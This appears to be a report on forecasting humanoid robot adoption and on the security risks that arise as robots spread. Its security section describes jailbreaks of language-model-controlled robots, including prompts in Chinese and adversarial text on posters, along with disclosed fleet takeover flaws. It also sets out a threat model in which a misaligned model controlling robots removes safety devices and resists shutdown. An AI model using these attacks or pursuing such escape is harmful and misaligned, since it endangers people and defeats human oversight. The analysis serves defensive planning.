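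## Finding why forecasters disagree and combining their forecasts

Two robot forecasts can be far apart for several reasons at once. Some of the reasons take only arithmetic to check, so it saves time to ask about them first:

1. Do the forecasts describe the same event, in the same year and for the same kinds of robot?
2. Do they start from the same count of existing robots?
3. Do the forecasters disagree about what robots will be able to do, and when?
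4. Do they disagree about how fast customers will adopt robots that work?
5. Do they disagree about whether advanced AI will speed up both?
6. Who gains if people believe each forecast, and could the forecast itself change the outcome?

Older forecasts show how much the starting count matters. In *Humanoid Robot Market Value*, ABI Research expected makers to ship 1,000 humanoids in 2025 and 182,000 in 2030, nearly tripling shipments every year. Makers actually shipped about 16,000 in 2025, and the same growth from that count would have put the 2030 forecast at 2.9 million. Makers will probably ship about 54,000 this year, and shipments would then need to grow only 35% a year to reach 182,000 in 2030, so ABI Research's once bold forecast is now pessimistic.

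Omdia's *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (2024) forecast 38,000 shipments in 2030. Makers also passed that number early, in the first nine months of 2026 by Counterpoint's count.

### Berg Insight against Interact Analysis

Berg Insight expects 26 million humanoids to ship in 2040, and Interact Analysis expects just over 700,000 in 2035. The first forecast is about 37 times the second, but it is for five years later. At Berg Insight's average growth rate of 63.7% a year, shipments would reach about 2.2 million in 2035. This estimate assumes steady growth, but another research firm, Yole Group, also expects more than two million that year, according to DQIndia's *Humanoid robots 2025*.

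The two firms also count different robots. Interact Analysis presents the 700,000 in its press release simply as annual shipments. Wang (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Production Surged Tenfold in 2025, But Commercial Deployments Remain Limited*, explains that the figure covers only "real-world applications", which leaves out robots for laboratories, data collection and entertainment. Wang is an analyst at the firm, so this reading is probably right. The firm expects real-world applications to be the dominant segment by 2035. If we assume their share is 70%, total annual shipments would be about a million humanoids. The firm's forecast would then reach the production threshold around 2035, earlier than its press release alone suggests.

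Interact Analysis starts its forecast from more than 20,000 humanoids made in 2025, while Berg Insight starts from 16,000. Starting Berg Insight's forecast from the higher count raises its figure for 2035 to 2.8 million, which widens the gap between the two forecasts.

| Adjustment | Berg Insight | Interact Analysis | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figures | 26 million in 2040 | 700,000 in 2035 | 37 |
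| Same year, 2035 | 2.2 million | 700,000 | 3.2 |
| All uses of humanoids | 2.2 million | 1 million | 2.2 |
| Same starting count, 20,000 in 2025 | 2.8 million | 1 million | 2.8 |

Because growth multiplies, a logarithmic scale is a sensible way to measure the gap. On that scale, comparing forecasts for the same year removes 68% of the gap, and counting all uses removes another 10%. Correcting the starting count adds 6% back. The remaining 28% reflects disagreement over whether shipments will double every 17 months or every 21. The true remainder is larger if Berg Insight counts only full-size humanoids, as its high price per robot suggests.

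Both growth rates are much slower than today's. If both firms restarted their forecasts from 54,000 in 2026 and kept their growth rates, Berg Insight's forecast would reach the production threshold in 2032 and Interact Analysis's in 2034. Interact Analysis might object that this year's extra robots went to laboratories and stages and are weak evidence of later demand.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about what the robots can do. Berg Insight's analyst Julia Wahlen says in I-Connect007, a trade publication, that the industry has already "reached an important commercial inflection point". Wang expects that point after 2032, because humanoids still can't combine autonomy, an acceptable return on investment and competence at several tasks. He also expects adoption to be slow, partly because safety standards for robots that work among people don't exist yet. Neither firm mentions advanced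 AI taking over the design or manufacture of robots, so different views on that probably explain little of the gap between their forecasts.

A conditional question can separate disagreement about ability from disagreement about adoption, which the published numbers can't do. Suppose the cautious forecaster expects one million humanoids to ship in 2035, but would expect two million if robots reached 99.9% reliability on common factory jobs in 2028. In this invented case, ability accounts for a factor of 2 in the gap between forecasts, and adoption for the remaining factor of 1.4.

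Incentives don't help explain this gap, because both firms make money by selling reports about the industry. Incentives matter more when a forecaster sells robots or shares.

Replacing Berg Insight with Roland Berger gives a very different result. Roland Berger's baseline for 2035 is ten million robots, about ten times the adjusted figure for Interact Analysis. It describes today's deployments as "dozens rather than thousands", puts software and the wider ecosystem three to five years behind the hardware, and thinks robots need another five to ten years to cope with open-ended environments. Wang could agree with nearly all of that. They disagree mostly about adoption, because Roland Berger expects robots that cost about $2 an hour to sell very quickly once they work.

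### RAND's stages and cruxes

Forecasters have been debating when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive for longer than they have been debating robots. AGI means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews the AGI debate for the research organisation RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it.

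The review separates three stages. The first is capability, when a system with a given ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or workflows include that ability. The third is social transformation, which begins when the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

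The gaps between stages can be long. Productivity across American manufacturing rose two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months.

Sarma and colleagues then look for cruxes, empirical questions on which different answers lead to different dates. They find three:

- The capability crux is whether developers can reach AGI by giving existing methods more computing power and data, or need fundamentally new approaches.
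- The diffusion crux is how fast AGI would change the economy once it existed. Optimists expect very capable systems to solve their own deployment problems. Sceptics point to regulation, liability, reorganisation and public opposition.
- The takeoff crux is how fast AI would keep improving after matching people at key mental tasks. Improvement might be gradual, or AI that automates AI research might compress years of progress into months. It might also run into bottlenecks in hardware, data or theory.

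People can combine these answers in many ways. For example, some economic sceptics expect AGI soon but think the economy won't change much until the 2040s or later.

Clearer definitions don't eliminate disagreement. Different framings of the same definition can still move survey answers by ten to fifteen years. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In one forecasting tournament, skilled general forecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risks after months of structured discussion. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from what people believed before they saw the evidence, such as how far they trust a trend or a historical comparison. A forecaster who finds such a difference should record it and keep both views, because averaging them would hide it.

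### What carries over to robots

The separation of capability from deployment carries over well to robots. A parcel-sorting record belongs to the capability stage, and the useful-work threshold to deployment. But robots also need a date for production, because they have to be manufactured, while an AI model can be copied without building a factory. Makers had already built tens of thousands of humanoids before most of the robots could do a paid job.

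This early production could shorten the gap between capability and deployment. If a maker developed a much better control model, it could send the update to robots that customers already own, and thousands might become useful in the same month. This would work only if the robots' existing hardware were good enough. Roland Berger's finding that advanced hands last less than a year in volume use suggests that many robots would not qualify.

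On the diffusion crux, the spread of electricity is a better guide to robots than the spread of ChatGPT, because an employer adopting robots has to buy machines, rearrange the site and train people to supervise them. Sarma and colleagues themselves list robotics and manufacturing among the things that could slow AGI's effects on the physical world.

The capability crux also applies to robots, but the shortage of training data is very different. Language models may use up the supply of good public text between 2026 and 2032, while robot developers never had a comparable supply of movement data. A forecaster can therefore believe that larger models will keep improving at language and still doubt that they will make robots reliable at handling objects.

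Disagreement about AI takeoff also affects forecasts for robots. AI that improves itself could quickly produce better software for controlling robots, but it could not produce gearboxes as quickly. Forethought's projections look so different from Epoch AI's in large part because they assume abundant AI labour and Epoch AI's don't.

RAND's warning about track records applies less to robots, because forecasts of humanoid shipments can be scored every year, as the old figures from Omdia and ABI Research show. A forecast of AGI's arrival can't be scored until AGI arrives. Forecasts of when robots will reach the useful-work threshold are closer to AGI forecasts, because robots have not reached it yet and few organisations publish the data needed to track their progress.

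Forecasts can also influence what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a schedule that the industry worked to keep. Robot forecasts could have the same effect through investment. Bank of America estimates that yearly funding for humanoid robotics rose from $0.7 billion in 2018 to $4.3 billion in 2025 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *More people will own a humanoid robot than a car by 2060*). Unitree has since listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, which Counterpoint Research takes as a sign of investors' confidence in the industry's long-term growth.

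Roland Berger reports that parts suppliers hesitate to invest in new capacity. If an optimistic forecast persuades a reducer maker to build a factory, production will reach its threshold sooner. The forecast does much less to bring forward the date when robots do useful work, because money buys training data and engineers but can't guarantee reliability. Optimism can also delay progress. If investors expected a million working robots by 2030 and got a million idle ones, they could stop funding the technology just as it was improving.

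### Observations that would move a reasonable forecaster

A crux is useful only if the forecaster decides in advance which evidence would count. Each piece of evidence below could appear by the end of 2028. The cut-off numbers are suggestions.

The best evidence about the robots' ability would come from a customer with no financial tie to the robot maker. If its records showed general-purpose robots doing at least three different jobs for a month, with 99.5% reliability and one supervisor for every twenty robots, all of Wang's conditions would be met at once. A cautious forecaster should then make the useful-work date several years earlier. If the best such records still show about 98% reliability on single jobs, an optimist should make the date later. Xiaomi's factory will give an early hint, because its recent pace of improvement implies 99.9% reliability around March 2027.

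On a related question, Metaculus forecasters raised the chance that a robot costing under $20,000 would be able to learn new tasks from video before 2030 from 45% in October 2025 to 74% by July 2026. Such a robot could arrive without settling the crux, because the question covers price and learning but not how often the robot fails.

The share of humanoids that go to factories and warehouses is the figure to watch for adoption. It was 18% in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Lichtenberg reports that Bank of America cites a Counterpoint projection that warehousing, car making and other manufacturing will account for 72% of installations by 2027. To reach that level, the share would have to quadruple in little more than a year. Adoption is fast if the share passes 50% by the first half of 2028,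 and slow if it is still below 25% then.

A share can rise just because laboratories stop buying, so the forecaster should check that the number of robots is rising too. Repeat orders are even better evidence. Wang found that subsidies, strategic investments and supply-chain partnerships drove most of the pilot projects in 2025, but a company that buys a second batch with its own money has probably found the first one worthwhile.

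The effect of advanced AI is harder to detect, because an ordinary surge in demand would also raise production. The clearest sign would be a fall in delays that money alone has not removed. If Chinese makers began opening factories in three months instead of the six to nine that Denain and Rivière consider realistic, or reducer output quadrupled by 2028 instead of 2030, a forecaster should give more weight to an AI-driven expansion. Reports that AI does most of a robot company's engineering would be weaker evidence. Sarma and colleagues make the same point about AI research, where more automation may be needed just to maintain the current pace.

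### Combining views into one distribution

After these steps, a planner will usually still have several credible views and no way to choose between them. The simplest solution is to write each view as a scenario, give each scenario a weight, and average the probabilities:

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + w₃P₃(t)

Here P(t) is the combined chance that the event has happened by date t, and each Pᵢ(t) is the chance if scenario i is true. Each w is the weight of a scenario, and the weights add up to 100%.

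ABI Research's *Humanoid Robots* (2026) describes three futures that could serve as a starting point. In the first, humanoids spread through the whole economy, including homes. In the second, which the firm considers most likely, they succeed mainly in industry and commerce. In the third, the technology stagnates and the number of makers falls from about 200 to 25. The firm gives no probabilities, so the weights and chances below, which refer to the useful-work threshold, are illustrations.

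| Scenario | Weight | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 25% | 60% | 95% | 100% |
| Middle | 45% | 10% | 50% | 85% |
| Slow | 30% | 0% | 5% | 25% |
| Combined | 100% | about 20% | about 48% | about 71% |

For 2032, the calculation is 0.25 × 95 + 0.45 × 50 + 0.30 × 5 = 47.75%. The combined distribution has its median in the first half of 2033, but it leaves a 29% chance that the threshold comes after 2036, mostly because of the slow scenario.

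The weights are the least certain part, so the forecaster should change them and see what happens.

| Weights (fast, middle, slow) | By end of 2029 | By end of 2032 | By end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, 45%, 30% | 20% | 48% | 71% |
| 35%, 45%, 20% | 26% | 57% | 78% |
| 15%, 45%, 40% | 14% | 39% | 63% |
| One third each | 23% | 50% | 70% |

Moving ten points of weight between the fast and slow scenarios changes the chance for 2032 by nine points. Across these rows, the median ranges from early 2032 to late 2034. These changes are modest for a planner whose security measures take five years, so debating whether the fast scenario should get 25% or 30% is not worth much time.

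The chances within each scenario can also be checked against shipment growth. If shipments start at 54,000 in 2026 and double every nine months, makers will have built about 1.4 million humanoids by the end of 2029, and roughly 70% of them would have to be doing paid work to reach the threshold. If shipments double every twelve months instead, makers will have built fewer than a million, too few to reach the threshold unless other general-purpose robots make up the difference. A 60% chance by 2029 therefore looks high, even for a fast scenario. Cutting it to 30% lowers the combined chance for 2029 from 20% to 12% and doesn't change the chances for later dates.

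The forecaster should use Bayes' rule to update the weights when new evidence arrives. The rule multiplies each weight by the chance of seeing the evidence in that scenario, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose the forecaster thinks the chance of a large repeat order from an unsubsidised customer in 2027 is 80% in the fast scenario, 40% in the middle one and 10% in the slow one. If the order comes, the weights become 49%, 44% and 7%, and the chance of reaching the threshold by the end of 2032 rises from 48% to 69%. If it doesn't come, the weights become 8%, 46% and 46%, and the chance falls to 33%. The forecaster can do this calculation before anyone places an order, to find out which observations are worth paying to collect.

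### Averages, copies and medians

Averaging the dates of different events is a mistake. If one forecaster expects the production threshold in 2031 and another expects the useful-work threshold in 2037, the average is 2034, which doesn't estimate the date of either event. If both forecasts were right, a planner who used 2034 would be three years late for the risks that come with large numbers of robots and three years early for the risks that come with capable ones.

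Averaging dates can mislead even when experts are forecasting the same event. If one expert says 2029 and another says 2045, the average is 2037, which neither thinks is likely. Averaging the probabilities they give each year keeps both dates in the combined forecast.

Forecasts that copy one another also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Goldman Sachs estimated in 2024 that the humanoid market could reach $38 billion by 2035. The World Economic Forum's *Humanoid robots offer both disruption and promise. Here's why* (2025) repeats the figure and credits the bank. Future Markets, Inc.'s *The Global Humanoid Robots Market 2025-2035* gives the same figure for 2035 and attributes it only to current market forecasts. These are probably one forecast rather than three that agree. Goldman Sachs has since raised its shipment forecast for 2035 more than fourfold, but the copies haven't changed.

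Bank of America and Counterpoint overlap less obviously. The bank has its own shipment forecast, 1.2 million humanoids in 2030, but takes its projection of who will buy them from Counterpoint. If Counterpoint is wrong about warehouses, the bank will be too. Forecasters who talk to the same companies and read the same reports can also make the same mistakes without copying each other.

A rough formula shows how much this matters. If n forecasts are equally uncertain and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is ρ, together they are worth about

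n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.6, an invented but plausible figure, are worth only about 1.6. The practical remedy is to trace each number to its origin, group the forecasts that share one, and give the whole group a single vote.

A median alone leaves out most of what a security planner needs. In October 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of a reliable, general household robot was August 2032, with a range from April 2029 to June 2038. Metaculus ranges normally cover the middle half of the forecast, so the crowd saw about a one-in-four chance that the robot would arrive before May 2029 and the same chance that it would arrive after June 2038. A planner who saw only the median might start a five-year security measure in 2027 and expect to finish on time. But the crowd's forecast implies at least a one-in-four chance that the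 measure would be finished three or more years after the robot arrived.

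## Which security risks depend on how many robots are in use

A date for the production threshold is useful for planning against risks that require many robots, but nearly irrelevant to others. Halting warehouses across a country would take thousands of robots with the same flaw, while photographing the inside of a laboratory takes only one hijacked robot there. Other risks depend mainly on what a robot can do, even if few exist.

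| What the risk needs | Risk | Date that matters |
|---|---|---|
| One robot in a sensitive place | Spying or sabotage | The day the first connected robot arrives there |
| Thousands of robots on one platform | A flaw or bad update that reaches all of them | The exposure threshold for each kind of place, often before the production threshold |
| Millions of robots in homes and streets | Mass surveillance | The exposure threshold for spying, which robot vacuums may already have passed |
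| Millions of robots in homes and streets | Many injuries at once | The exposure threshold for injuries, probably after the production threshold |
| Greater ability, whatever the number | Misuse for violence | When a robot can do the harmful act at all, probably before the useful-work threshold |
| Greater ability, whatever the number | A misaligned model in control of robot bodies | When robots can work for long periods without people, near the useful-work threshold |

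A platform here means whatever a group of robots share, such as software, passwords, cloud servers or an AI model. A misaligned model pursues goals its developers and users don't want.

### One robot in a sensitive place

IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that police in Nottinghamshire, England, have begun testing a Unitree Go2 robot dog. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* reports that the Sellafield nuclear site is bringing in robot dogs to reduce workers' exposure. A robot at a guarded site like Sellafield carries cameras, microphones and a radio inside, so it could be valuable to a spy even if it were the only one in the country.

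Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, examined Unitree's G1 humanoid. Every 300 seconds, without notifying its operator, the robot sent servers abroad a report on its battery, joints, orientation and running software services. It also handles sound, video and 3D maps internally, but the researchers could not confirm that it sent any of these out. Recorded Future, which sells threat intelligence, nevertheless states in a caption that the G1 was transmitting audio and video. The undisclosed reporting is worrying enough at a sensitive site, but the study doesn't prove espionage.

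The evidence against an older Unitree robot dog, the Go1, is stronger. Recorded Future reports that in 2025 researchers found an undocumented remote-access service that could let outsiders locate the robots around the world and watch their live camera feeds.

A hijacked robot can also be used to attack other computers. Mayoral-Vilches and his co-authors ran an AI hacking agent on the G1's own processor. The agent mapped the manufacturer's servers and prepared attacks on them, which the researchers chose not to carry out. Mayoral-Vilches founded Alias Robotics, which sells robot security, so he benefits if buyers are alarmed. The study also rates the G1's security as the most mature the researchers have seen in a commercial robot, so other robots may be more vulnerable.

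Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, audited a Unitree Go2 from its radio to its circuit board and found ten weaknesses.

| Layer | Weaknesses | What they concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and control | 5 | Wireless set-up, encryption, network passwords |
| Core components | 4 | The AI model, the phone app, ownership of the robot's cloud account |
| External ports | 1 | Access to the robot's basic software |

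Together, the ten flaws could let an attacker take over a robot, extract private data or replace its software. Only one concerned the AI model. Huang and colleagues describe all ten as previously undocumented, but at least one, an encryption key shared by every Go2, was already public. Their paper doesn't mention a response from Unitree.

### Thousands of robots on one platform

In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the wireless set-up of Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. The flaw gave anyone within Bluetooth range complete control of the robot. An infected robot could infect others nearby without human help.

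IEEE Spectrum reports that the two researchers first contacted Unitree in May and that the company stopped answering in July. Nine days after the researchers went public, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed new flaws in the G1 that also let attackers take over the robot by Bluetooth. Unitree cooperated this time, fixing the flaws in its cloud service within about two months and paying Laflamme $5,000 (Paganini, 2026, *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*). The flaws in the robots themselves were harder to fix, and The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* found no confirmed repaired version of the robot's software as of 27 August.

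Laflamme tested the spread on only two robots in one room, so nobody knows how far a chain of infections would go. That would depend on how close together the robots are. A chain might spread further among fifty robots in one warehouse than among a thousand in separate laboratories, which are too far apart to infect one another by Bluetooth.

A server flaw can let an attacker reach robots from any distance. In February 2026, Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, tried to steer his own DJI robot vacuum with a game controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI, and the company's servers gave him owner access to nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, according to *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He could have watched through their cameras, listened through their microphones and drawn floor plans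 of the homes. He reported the flaw instead of exploiting it.

The shared servers also made the repair quick. DJI sent out automatic patches on 8 and 10 February, according to Vacuum Wars' *DJI Romo Robot Vacuum Security Flaw Exposes Data*. Gadget Flow's *The DJI robot vacuum hack that let someone peek into 7,000 homes* reports that DJI also paid Azdoufal $30,000.

Attackers have good reason to prefer servers to single robots. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* reports that Juraj Janosik of the security company ESET expects them to use stolen passwords and target fleet-management consoles, cloud services and update channels, because each can give them access to many machines at once.

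### Why shared parts make risks grow together

Suppose a country has 10,000 robots and hackers take over an average of 100 a year. Every row has this average, but the worst years are very different.

| How the robots are built | Typical year | Bad year |
|---|---|---|
| Each robot has its own independent flaws | About 100 hijacked | About 120 hijacked |
| Five separate platforms of 2,000 robots | None hijacked | 2,000 hijacked, about once in 20 years |
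| One platform for all 10,000 | None hijacked | All 10,000 hijacked, about once in 100 years |

A long period without incidents is weak evidence that a shared platform is secure. Splitting the market among five platforms makes incidents more frequent but limits the size of each one.

The limit holds only if the five platforms are separate, and robots from competing makers can share AI models, cloud services or parts. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that many newer systems use the same few general-purpose vision models to interpret camera images, so a weakness in one of those models passes to every system built on it. Similarly, if several makers adopt a general-purpose language model such as GPT-6 Astra, a trick that works on one maker's robot may work on the others.

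The same arithmetic gives a way to estimate an exposure threshold. The number of robots at which an attack could cause a given harm is

N = H / (s × a × p)

H is the level of harm, s is the share of robots on the attacked platform, a is the share of those that the attack reaches, and p is the chance that a hijacked robot causes one unit of harm. For example, if H is 1,000 injuries, s is 25%, a is 10% and p is 2%, the threshold is two million robots. If the platform's share rises to 50%, the threshold falls to one million, so it is reached sooner even if total production doesn't change.

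### Robots that accept harmful commands

A jailbreak is an input that gets an AI model to ignore its safety rules. In 2024 and 2025, researchers showed that carefully worded requests could make robots controlled by language models break those rules, even without access to the model's inner workings. *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early work. Jailbreaking a robot requires commands it can physically carry out, not just harmful text, so some researchers designed attacks to produce working robot code. Researchers also found cases in which the model's reply sounded safe but its actions weren't.

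The Go2 audit included a small test of this kind. The robot's AI model rejected inappropriate prompts in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and other unsafe dialogue. Huang and colleagues argue that similar prompts could lead to dangerous movement on robots that take spoken orders. This is plausible, but their published result concerns only speech.

More recent attacks don't require talking to the robot. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a research organisation for the safety of AI in physical machines, describe trials in which text on posters and bags misled real robots. The text worked in different lighting and from different distances and angles. In other experiments, similar text has steered self-driving systems and drones. A sign can mislead every robot of the same kind that passes it, so the risk exists even with one robot in use and grows as more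 robots pass the sign.

At GEEKCon in Shanghai, researchers hijacked robots with voice commands and with short-range radio, and showed that the attack could spread to nearby robots. Test results on one model don't reliably predict results on the next, so a buyer whose robot switches to a new model needs the tests repeated.

### What researchers have and haven't studied

Attacks on machine vision are the best-studied part of the field. Li and colleagues reviewed more than 500 papers and listed nearly 30 methods, dating back to 2017, for fooling visual perception alone. Researchers tested most of these methods on stored images or in simulators. Li and colleagues found less work on systems that combine several sensors, on how stable a robot's plans are during a jailbreak, and on open-ended interaction with people.

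Ma and colleagues criticise the field for treating language-model weaknesses and machine weaknesses separately. Some failures come from the two combined. For example, a plan can be correct in words and still require dangerous force, and a movement that is safe in one position can be harmful in another. Huang and colleagues complain that discussion of robot security concentrates on the AI model and neglects the radios, apps and servers around it.

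The amount of research on an attack is a poor guide to how likely it is. The most serious flaws in the Go2 and the DJI vacuums were shared keys and missing ownership checks, which are ordinary mistakes in connected products. A planner who went by the number of papers would spend too much on protecting cameras from misleading pictures and too little on access controls.

### Millions of robots near people

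There are already enough household robots in use for mass spying, although not all of them have cameras. The pattern of a robot vacuum's network traffic can reveal when people are active at home, even without a camera image.

Most of the cases here come from researchers, but a hacker has already used Ecovacs vacuums to shout obscenities and racial slurs in people's homes. To watch a whole country, an attacker would need access to several makers' servers. But a leak from one maker could expose thousands of homes, so spying becomes a risk with far fewer than a million robots in use.

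Injuring many people at once would require machines that can hurt people, and some consumer products may be able to. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in a second paper titled *Cybersecurity AI*, found that someone nearby could send motor commands to a powered exoskeleton, and could potentially turn off a window-cleaning robot's suction while it was attached to the glass. The researchers demonstrated access but inferred the physical danger, since they did not injure anyone or drop a robot.

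Humanoids are heavy enough to injure people, but few are in homes yet. According to Humanoid.guide's *Unitree exhibits G1 at IFA amid unresolved security questions*, 74% of the humanoids that Unitree sold in 2025 went to universities, research institutions and individual developers. In the illustration above, the attack that injures 1,000 people when there are two million robots would injure 25 if there were 50,000. That would still be serious, but ordinary emergency services could cope with it.

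### Risks that depend on ability

An attacker can use a much less reliable robot than an employer can. A robot that fails half the time is useless on a production line, but it may be good enough for someone who needs to succeed only once. Robots could therefore become useful for violence well before they reach the useful-work threshold.

Some robots already pose security risks. In April 2026, Ukrainian forces captured a Russian position using only unmanned systems, according to Recorded Future. Alt and colleagues warn that terrorists could also use civilian drones. Humanoids add little to these dangers for now, because drones are cheaper and faster and don't need to open doors to reach a target.

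Alt and colleagues are more concerned about what very capable robots would make possible. A misaligned model controlling a robot with hands could remove safety devices from the robot's body or help build more robots. Shutting down a fleet could mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, unless every robot kept a network connection that attackers could also use. They also fear that automated armies would make coups easier, because a few leaders would no longer need thousands of soldiers to obey them.

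They call these ideas intuitions, and the evidence is mostly theoretical. One objection is that a misaligned model doesn't need robots, because it could pay people to do physical work or deceive them into doing it. Robots still fail nearly half of their trials in unfamiliar homes, so for now people would be far more useful to it. That would change once robots could run factories and repair one another without people, so the useful-work threshold is a better guide here than the production threshold. The number of robots would still determine how much such a model could do. For coups, the relevant number is the share of one country's forces that machines have replaced, which global robot sales don't show.

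### Dependence on a few makers

Research firms' estimates of the share of the world's humanoids that two Chinese companies, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped in the first half of 2026 range from just over half to about three-quarters. A serious flaw at either one could affect a large part of the world's supply. Chinese firms made nearly all of the humanoids, so a buyer who avoids both companies will probably still depend on China.

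The United States treats this dependence as a national security risk. In July 2026, the FCC, the American communications regulator, stopped authorising most new models of foreign-made advanced robots. It said that foreign supply could be cut off or disrupted, and that weak cybersecurity could threaten critical infrastructure. Supporters of the decision can point to the G1's undisclosed reports and to Unitree's silence in 2025. They can also argue that careful testing before purchase isn't enough, because a maker can change the software after the sale.

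Critics see the order as a trade barrier. It applies to every foreign country, but *FCC bans foreign robots and inverters over China fears* (Constantin, 2026) argues that its target is China, and *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes that view as widespread. Unitree has warned investors that its future models may not reach American buyers. *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026), published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts argue the restrictions could slow American robotics research. The analysts have an interest in saying so, but the argument is reasonable because many laboratories use Unitree's robots for their low price.

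We can't tell from the published flaws whether the risk comes from the robots being Chinese. A shared key endangers a robot's owner in Shanghai as much as one in Chicago. Researchers also test Unitree's robots more than others because they are affordable and easy to buy, so other makers may have clean records only because few people have tested their robots. Makris has asked whether the flaws are deliberate or careless, and considers both equally bad.

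The American rule is poorly targeted as a remedy for insecure products. It lets already authorised models, including Unitree's main products, stay on sale despite known flaws, but generally blocks new foreign models even if they are much more secure. Makers are allowed to send security updates to authorised robots until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. If that permission ended then, older robots could become less secure.

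The rule makes more sense as a response to dependence on Chinese suppliers. Even a perfectly secure Chinese robot would leave its owner short of parts and updates if China and the United States stopped trading. Only another supplier can solve that problem, and American makers have a better chance of becoming one if they don't have to compete with cheap new imports. This protection will mean higher prices for their customers, and some will wait longer for robots.

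### The attackers' own timeline

Attackers need AI that is good at software, which is where AI has advanced fastest, so they don't have to wait for robots to improve.

In their study of consumer robots, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues gave an AI agent the product names of a lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner. With people supervising, the agent helped them find 38 flaws in about seven hours, and they rated 30 of these high or critical. A single set of credentials gave access to at least 267 lawnmowers. The team tried to contact all three makers, and the exoskeleton company replied that it wasn't accepting security reports.

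According to the paper's abstract, such work used to take months, but the paper's own estimate for human experts is 33 hours. By the paper's figures, which are described as approximate, the AI agent was about five times as fast. A separate human team found similar flaws in the exoskeleton in about five hours. AI has probably changed who can do the work more than how fast it gets done. Azdoufal had no plan to break into anything, but an AI coding assistant helped him reach thousands of homes.

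Once a flaw is published, attackers can work on an exploit while the maker works on a fix. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) cites a study of open-source software in which 23% of exploits appeared within a week and half within a month. Unitree took about two months to fix its cloud service in 2026, and still had no confirmed fix for the robots themselves when Laflamme published. If robots follow the same pattern as other software, attackers will often be ready before owners are protected. AI is likely to increase the attackers' lead, because it can already turn a published flaw into a working attack for an average of $2.77, according to research that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite.

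Defenders can use the same tools. A maker could run an AI agent on each new product before selling it, and a few hours of testing would have caught many of the flaws described here. Whether AI favours attackers therefore depends largely on whether makers look for flaws, accept reports of them, and can deliver repairs quickly.

If AI advances quickly, capable robots will probably arrive early, and attackers will be more capable too. The same defences may therefore be weaker in the fast scenario than in the middle one, so moving the middle scenario's dates forward may not be enough to plan for the fast one.

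### Can security wait for commercial scale?

There are sensible reasons to wait. Criminals have little to gain from a few thousand laboratory robots, and early security spending may protect designs that makers soon drop. Even Recorded Future, which has an interest in warning about threats, expects the first major incident with a physical robot sometime in the next decade.

Mass injuries by humanoids are not yet a serious risk, because too few humanoids are near people. Outages are also not a serious risk in places that don't yet depend on robots. If every humanoid in a factory stopped today, people could usually take over the work. These risks become serious only once enough humanoids are near people or a place depends on robots, but preparing for them may have to start years earlier.

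Some security risks arise before robots reach commercial scale. One robot is enough to put a sensitive site at risk, the DJI and Ecovacs cases show that household robots can already be used for spying, and drones are already used for violence. A hospital or police force therefore needs to plan its security checks around the arrival of its first robot rather than the production threshold.

Humanoid fleets are the hardest case. They are too small today for a catastrophe, and the current machines may wear out before large fleets exist, but their insecure software can outlast the hardware. Unitree used the same encryption key in several robot dogs and humanoids, so one shortcut weakened the security of all of them. If makers reuse today's code and server designs in robots built by the million, those robots will have the same flaws.

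## How long security measures take to reach robots

A maker that finds a flaw in its own servers can repair it once and protect every robot that connects to them. A law takes years to reach the same robots. Security lead time starts with the decision to adopt a measure, but attackers don't wait for that decision, so a planner also has to count the time before anyone notices the problem. That makes five delays:

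1. Noticing the problem. Someone finds a weakness, and a person with the power to act hears about it.
2. Agreeing on a rule or design. Lawmakers negotiate, or engineers settle on a technical standard.
3. The transition period. A new law usually gives makers months or years to comply.
4. Building the measure into new models. Engineers redesign and test the robot, and factories switch to the new version.
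5. Replacing or updating machines already sold. Owners install an update, add a part or eventually buy a new robot.

Makers can do much of the redesign during the transition period, but few will spend heavily on it before they know the requirements.

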